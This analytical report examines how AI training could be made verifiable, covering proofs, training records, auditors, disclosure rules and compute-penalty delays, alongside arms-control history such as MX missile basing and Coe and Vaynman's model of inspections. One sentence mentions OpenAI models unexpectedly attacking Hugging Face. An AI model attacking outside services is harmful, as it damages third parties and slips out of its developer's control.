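Zero-knowledge proofs could make the cluster unnecessary. They certify mathematically that a computation gave a certain result and reveal nothing else about it. The scheme in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) hides the training examples and intermediate calculations but reveals fingerprints, some totals, and whether the training followed an agreed policy, such as a quota on certain data. The obstacle is the work of producing the proof. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model because it runs for a long time, each step depends on the previous one, and it takes orders of magnitude more computation.

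*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a narrower kind of proof. A company commits to a model's weights and proves, without revealing them, that the model has a stated loss on a given text. The paper calls this "proof of training", but it concerns a saved model, not the steps that led to it. It could still help with OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity, since an inspector could confirm a company's figure without receiving the model. The company would have to commit to the weights before it saw the text, and the inspector would still have to find out whether the company had a better model elsewhere.

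### What developers disclose now

Few companies offer anything close to a full training record. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, developers list the main datasets and the web domains from which they took the most material. A publisher can check whether its site is listed. But nothing ties the list to a particular training run, and the public can't tell whether it is complete, though the Commission can demand further documents. The declarations of sea-launched cruise missiles that accompanied START I had similar weaknesses.

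OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Deadlines followed in December. The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and by then each is also to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027 and that no date is set for the auditors to finish.

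An auditor inside a company could learn far more than an EU summary contains. But *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says only that the auditor will "monitor model safety", and the published commitments do not mention training records. An auditor who starts in January can't rerun a segment of last summer's training if the company deleted the model's saved states. The January standards would be a good place to require companies to keep them.

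Some developers publish much more. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, whose developers release the finished weights, from open-source models such as OLMo, whose developers also release the data and the recipe. But because of rounding, someone who follows OLMo's recipe gets a similar but not identical model, and so can't confirm that the released weights came from that recipe.

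| Disclosure | What outsiders receive | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| EU summary | A public list of the main data sources | Whether a source is on the list |
| Outside auditor | Whatever access the company gives the auditor | The public has to rely on the auditor |
| Open weights (Qwen, DeepSeek) | The finished model | How the model behaves and what happens inside it |
| Open source (OLMo) | The model, data and recipe | What the published data contain, and whether the recipe gives a similar model |
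| Fully auditable (Open-1B) | All of these, with saved states and a fingerprint for every step | Whether any pretraining step happened as reported |

The leading companies are very unlikely to move to the bottom of this table, because that would mean giving their models away. But they could keep records as complete as Open-1B's and show them only to an auditor.

### What a complete record leaves unknown

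Even if a developer kept a perfect record and checkers reran every step, the checkers would know exactly which data, code and settings produced the model, but not how it would behave. Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they argue that a full audit lets an auditor be certain which biases a model may have. Open-1B trained on some 400 billion tokens, or roughly 300 billion words, which would take a person about 1,900 years to read at 300 words a minute without a break. Even reading all of them wouldn't be enough. OpenAI could look up anything about its own training, and its models still surprised it by attacking Hugging Face.

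An audit of the record also won't flag harmful material that the developer openly declared, unless a separate rule bans it. Baker and colleagues note more broadly that inspectors may be able to prove that a company stayed under a limit on the number of operations used to train a model, but somebody still has to show that the limit reduces the danger. The record ends when training does, so it doesn't show which model the company deploys or what tools it gives that model.

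A good record would be most useful after something had gone wrong. Investigators could test the saved states to find when a behaviour first appeared. If the behaviour persisted once it appeared, they could start with the middle state and halve the range each time, so 1,000 saved states would need only about ten tests. They could then examine the data used between the last state without the behaviour and the first state with it, remove whatever looked responsible, and retrain from the earlier state to see whether the behaviour came back.

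## What verifiable design costs

A training record like Open-1B's slows training, takes up storage and gives thieves more to steal. Other kinds of verifiable design can reduce performance, cost money, expose secrets and make the design harder to change later. A feature can have a small drawback in one of these respects and a large one in another. The American plan for the MX missile had all four drawbacks. The Carter administration wanted to hide the missiles from Soviet targeting while still letting Soviet satellites count them.

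### Counting missiles and hiding them again

In *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, a Congressional Budget Office study, Soule and Davison (1979) expected the Soviet Union to be able to destroy more than 90% of America's land-based missiles by the early to mid-1980s. To counter this threat, the Pentagon planned to hide 200 new ten-warhead MX missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters in Nevada and Utah, with one missile in each cluster of 23 shelters. Soviet planners would have to aim at all 4,600 shelters to be sure of destroying every missile.

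But an empty shelter looks like a full one, so a dishonest owner could have put extra missiles in every cluster. GAO's *The MX Weapon System* (1981), a report from the US General Accounting Office, describes how the designers dealt with this:

- Workers would assemble the missiles and launchers in a separate area that satellites could easily watch.
- Special roads would connect this area to the clusters. The transporter weighed about 1.6 million pounds with its load and could use only these roads, so missiles couldn't go anywhere else.
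- Barriers would separate each cluster from the road network. Crews would have to remove a barrier to deliver a missile, which would leave a visible trace, like a broken seal.
- Each shelter roof would have two view ports under five feet of earth. At least once a year, crews would dig them out and open them so that satellites could look inside.

Opening the ports would show Soviet analysts where every missile was, so the crews would have to hide the missiles again. The transporter would drive from shelter to shelter, and at each stop it could leave the missile, collect it or pretend to do either, while its body blocked the view from above. In an earlier version of the plan, described in Time, each shelter held 96 tons of weights, which the transporter would pick up when it dropped off a missile so that Soviet sensors wouldn't detect a lighter load. The transporter would also give off the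 same heat and gamma rays whether or not it carried a missile. After a full round of stops, the chance that any one shelter held the missile would again be 1 in 23.

The Air Force estimated that the barriers and view ports would add about $1 billion. It put the cost of developing, buying and operating the whole system until 2000 at $33.5 billion in 1978 dollars, or $34.2 billion with new requirements. The barriers and view ports therefore came to about 3% of the programme's cost. That figure leaves out any extra cost of the shelters themselves, as well as the cost of the assembly area and special roads, which GAO called the primary basis for verification. Vertical shelters were the cheapest design, according to Soule and Davison, but concerns about counting the missiles inside them led the administration to consider horizontal ones.

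GAO concluded that controlling assembly and delivery should be enough to prevent anyone from secretly adding missiles. It judged that some of the extra features, especially the view ports, appeared unnecessary, and recommended that the Pentagon study them again. The Pentagon had also included them to set a precedent for any future Soviet mobile missile. *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, a chapter of a 1981 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, helps explain why that mattered. It warned that extra missiles could be especially hard to detect once they were in shelters, and that a country with spare shelters could quickly fill them from a stockpile. Of the four features, only the view ports would let an observer find a missile already inside. They were therefore a poor use of money for American shelters alone, but the precedent might have been valuable for inspecting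 Soviet shelters.

According to the same chapter, verifiability would have limited design freedom. Negotiators would have had to agree on weapon deployment and daily operations in more detail than ever before, and to design each American procedure with a hypothetical Soviet missile in mind. By early 1981 the Air Force had already replaced a special railway with roads and reduced the view ports per shelter from four to two. Under a detailed treaty, it might have needed Soviet consent for such changes.

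For missiles on surface ships, the main drawback would have been reduced performance. A visible feature identifying the ships that carried missiles would have helped Soviet forces find and follow them. According to the chapter, this would likely have made the ships' chance of surviving an attack very low.

### Why Reagan dropped the shelters

Ronald Reagan cancelled the shelters on 2 October 1981 and put a limited number of MX missiles in existing silos. He argued that however many shelters America built, "the Soviets can build more missiles, more quickly, and just as cheaply" (Reagan Library, 1981). Carter's Defense Department had made a similar estimate, that a shelter would cost the United States no more than a warhead would cost the Soviet Union, but had hoped this would discourage Moscow from a race.

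If the two sides' costs were about equal, the plan depended heavily on a limit on Soviet warheads. Soule and Davison estimated that a system from which 1,000 American warheads would survive an attack would cost $27 billion if the Soviet Union had 3,900 warheads on its multiple-warhead land-based missiles, $35 billion if it had 5,928, and $63 billion if it had 23,000. Verification features costing $1 billion were cheap by comparison if they helped to preserve a treaty. But SALT II was still unratified and would have expired in 1985 anyway, before the shelters were finished.

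Local opposition may also have mattered, though Reagan denied it. In May 1981 the Mormon Church, to which about 69% of Utah's people belonged, objected that in an attack "one segment of the population would bear a disproportionate share of the burden". The Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment* (1981) reports this objection and adds that some critics on the right disliked a basing plan that they thought arms control had dictated. *Thinking about Strategic Defense*, an article in Reason, claimed that the whole idea came from the SALT II negotiations and not from defence needs. This is an exaggeration, because the shelters were a response to a real problem, which was that Soviet warheads could destroy missiles in the existing silos. But those silos were easy to count and needed no view ports, whereas verification had made the shelter design more complicated and easier to attack politically.

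### The access that reassures also exposes

The risk of revealing secrets limits how much verification a state will accept, even when the money is trivial. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a bargain between a state that might arm and another that monitors it. The first state will keep to a limit only if

chance of being caught × value of the agreement ≥ chance that cheating succeeds × gain from the new weapons − cost of building them.

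Suppose that secret arming has a 20% chance of success in each round, that the weapons would be worth 10 units and cost 0.5, and that the agreement is worth 3. Leaving out a small adjustment for delay, the expected net gain from arming is 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 = 1.5, half the value of the agreement, so the chance of being caught has to be at least 50%. A successful programme would be discovered anyway, which accounts for 20 percentage points. Monitors have to supply the other 30 by detecting at least 38% of the 80% of attempts that fail. If the weapons were worth 15 units, monitors would have to detect about 79% of failed attempts.

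Monitoring also has an upper limit, because inspectors who see too much can use what they learn in a war or an arms race. An agreement is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough monitoring to deter cheating. In the model, if monitoring revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

Iraq is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. The office responsible for hiding its banned weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow. Inspections thorough enough to show that the programmes had ended would also have shown how to reach him. Iraq obstructed the inspections, which American officials took as evidence of hidden weapons. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of air and land forces partly because they would have revealed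 how low its stocks of war material were. Instead, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed verification while limiting the secrets exposed. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but later decided that these would reveal too many of their own secrets. They settled for a permanent team of inspectors at the Votkinsk factory, who could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was a banned type without learning the technical details of the permitted ones.

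Coe and Vaynman chose and interpreted these cases themselves. Nobody can test their claim that Iraq would have accepted full inspections if Saddam had felt safe, though recordings of his meetings support it. Their model also treats monitoring as free, because inspectors cost very little compared with weapons. That assumption fits AI less well, because a developer may have to slow its training to make it checkable.

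### Daley's proposal

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, applies the argument to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let monitors check it. Daley argues that the monitors would need data on chips, networks and workloads, which could also reveal how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, which buildings do secret work and how a leading company organises its training.

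His answer is a requirement he calls filterability. Monitoring equipment should separate the compliance signal from secret information, so that an inspector learns whether a run broke the limit and as little else as possible. The inspected side should also be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and disclosed. The 1987 factory sensor worked roughly this way, and Shavit's trusted cluster would too.

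Repeated small disclosures can together reveal a lot. Suppose a data centre reports each day only whether a large training run is under way. After a year, a rival would know when each run started and ended, and could probably guess when the next model was due. Quarterly reports would reveal less, but a rival might learn of a breach only after the company had finished and copied the model. Daley therefore wants engineers to test how much a system leaks under repeated questions, and when an adversary combines the answers with satellite images, power use and hiring records.

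If AI gets better at drawing conclusions from monitoring data, each side will want to share less of it, and the other side will then be less certain of compliance and ask for more access. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow tasks, but he says some leakage is unavoidable and nobody has established that filtering would work against a determined state.

### Turning extra computation into delay

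The cost in performance is easier to measure when it takes the form of extra computation. Let m be the compute penalty, meaning how many times as much computation a legible system needs to match an ordinary one. Let g be the yearly growth in effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. After t years a developer has gᵗ times as much effective compute as it started with, so it makes up for the penalty when gᵗ = m. The delay in years is therefore

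t = log m / log g.

If g is 10, a 10% penalty (m = 1.1) delays progress by about 15 days (0.041 years), and a 100-fold penalty delays it by two years. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) arrive at 10 in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, by multiplying three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for what a dollar of hardware can do, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to be conservative.

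Recent evidence suggests a somewhat higher figure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of leading language models grows five times a year. Multiplying this by 3 for algorithmic progress gives a g of 15. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same growth in compute but estimates algorithmic progress at two to six times a year, so g could be from 10 to 30. The table applies all three values to penalties that developers have measured or estimated.

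| Extra computation | Delay if g = 10 | Delay if g = 15 | Delay if g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more | 15 days | 13 days | 10 days |
| 61% more (deterministic training at its slowest) | 76 days | 64 days | 51 days |
| 5 times (Open-1B's reproducible software) | 8 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 100 times (sparse models, low estimate) | 2 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 1,000 times (sparse models, high estimate) | 3 years | 2.6 years | 2 years |

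Penalties multiply, so their delays add up. With a g of 15, a developer that accepted both deterministic training and another 10% penalty would be about 11 weeks behind. A penalty that applies to only part of the work causes a much shorter delay. If a developer used the 100-fold method for 0.1% of its computation, its total computation would rise by about 10%, and the delay would be 13 days instead of 1.7 years. This is the best argument for using sparse models only to study a few important behaviours. The table leaves out full latent reasoning because the penalty for giving it up is still unknown.

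The algorithmic part of g is the least certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median of about tenfold a year from a small set of models, with individual results ranging from twofold to 400-fold, and describes its method as quite unreliable.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that many measured algorithmic gains come from using more compute, since some methods help only at large scale. A developer with less usable compute would then also lose some of these gains. In the extreme case, where all algorithmic progress worked this way, g in the formula would be 5, the growth in compute alone. The 10% penalty would then cause a delay of 22 days, and the 100-fold penalty a delay of 2.9 years.

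Growth in compute could slow too. Epoch AI expects training runs to last about nine months around 2027, and longer runs to make little economic sense. Its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to build time. Slower growth would make every penalty in the table last longer.

Losing the freedom to change a design could do more damage than a fixed penalty, because it slows growth. Suppose an agreement froze a developer's algorithms while a rival kept improving. The developer's effective compute would grow fivefold a year and the rival's 15-fold, so the developer would fall about five months further behind each year. A real agreement would probably freeze much less, because Genewein and colleagues attribute most algorithmic progress to many small improvements, most of which inspectors could approve routinely.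 Inspectors would have to work quickly, though. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the chemical weapons treaty's 1997 inspection rules still largely work, while AI capabilities change every six to 24 months.

They also point out the cost of staff. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The 232 chip inspectors in Shavit's estimate would cost about $30 million a year at $130,000 each, or $116 million at $500,000 each. Checking chips may not require such expensive staff, but judging whether a new model design is still legible probably would.

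### Who pays, and why one company may refuse

A government that pays to make its missiles countable gets much of the benefit itself, because its rival may accept similar limits. An AI company spends computation and time to make its models legible, but much of the benefit goes to the public and even to its competitors.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two equal companies could each spend $100 million on legibility and save $150 million in debugging. If only one does so, its models come out later and $300 million of business moves to the other. The outcomes are:

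| | Rival adopts legible design | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Company adopts it** | $50 million gain | $250 million loss |
| **Company refuses** | $300 million gain | No change |

Each company does better by refusing verifiable design, whatever the other does, even though both would gain if both adopted it. A joint promise doesn't solve this, because each would still gain by breaking it. They need a way to check each other or a law that binds them both. If both took the 10% penalty, each would be delayed by about 13 days and the same company would stay ahead, but customers would wait longer.

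Companies outside the agreement would still gain ground. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, estimates that the computation needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. Competitors can therefore follow quickly. A company would rarely lose its lead through a two-week delay, but it almost certainly would through a delay of nearly two years.

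A country's willingness to accept monitoring may also depend on whether it is ahead in AI. Daley reasons that if a large lead would bring a lasting advantage, the leader has little reason to let others see what it is doing, though countries behind it would welcome monitoring. The agreement he proposes is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to last.

### When legibility pays for itself

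Missile engineers would have collected telemetry even without a treaty, because they needed it to find faults. Some kinds of AI legibility, such as written reasoning and saved states, could pay for themselves in the same way by helping developers trace faults. For a $1 billion training run, spending $100 million on better records would pay for itself on average if it raised the chance of rescuing an otherwise wasted run by ten percentage points. The same reasoning can't justify a 100-fold penalty, since the developer could rerun the training many times for less.

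Debugging gives a company a reason to make its models legible to its own staff, but not to outsiders. The company can read a model's full reasoning while hiding it from customers, as several now do, and can delete saved states as soon as its engineers have finished with them. Keeping these records longer and giving auditors secure access to them would cost far less than creating them, so a regulator could get the most verification for the least money by focusing on these two steps.

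Customers might pay for legibility if they could recognise it. A bank or hospital that hires a company to fine-tune a model can supply its own data and ask for a repeatable training run. Some would accept slower training to know what they had bought. Most users of a general chatbot can't inspect how it was made, so a careful company looks much the same as a careless one that makes the same claims. An auditor's published findings could help them tell the two apart, provided the auditor had enough access to find problems and was free to report them.
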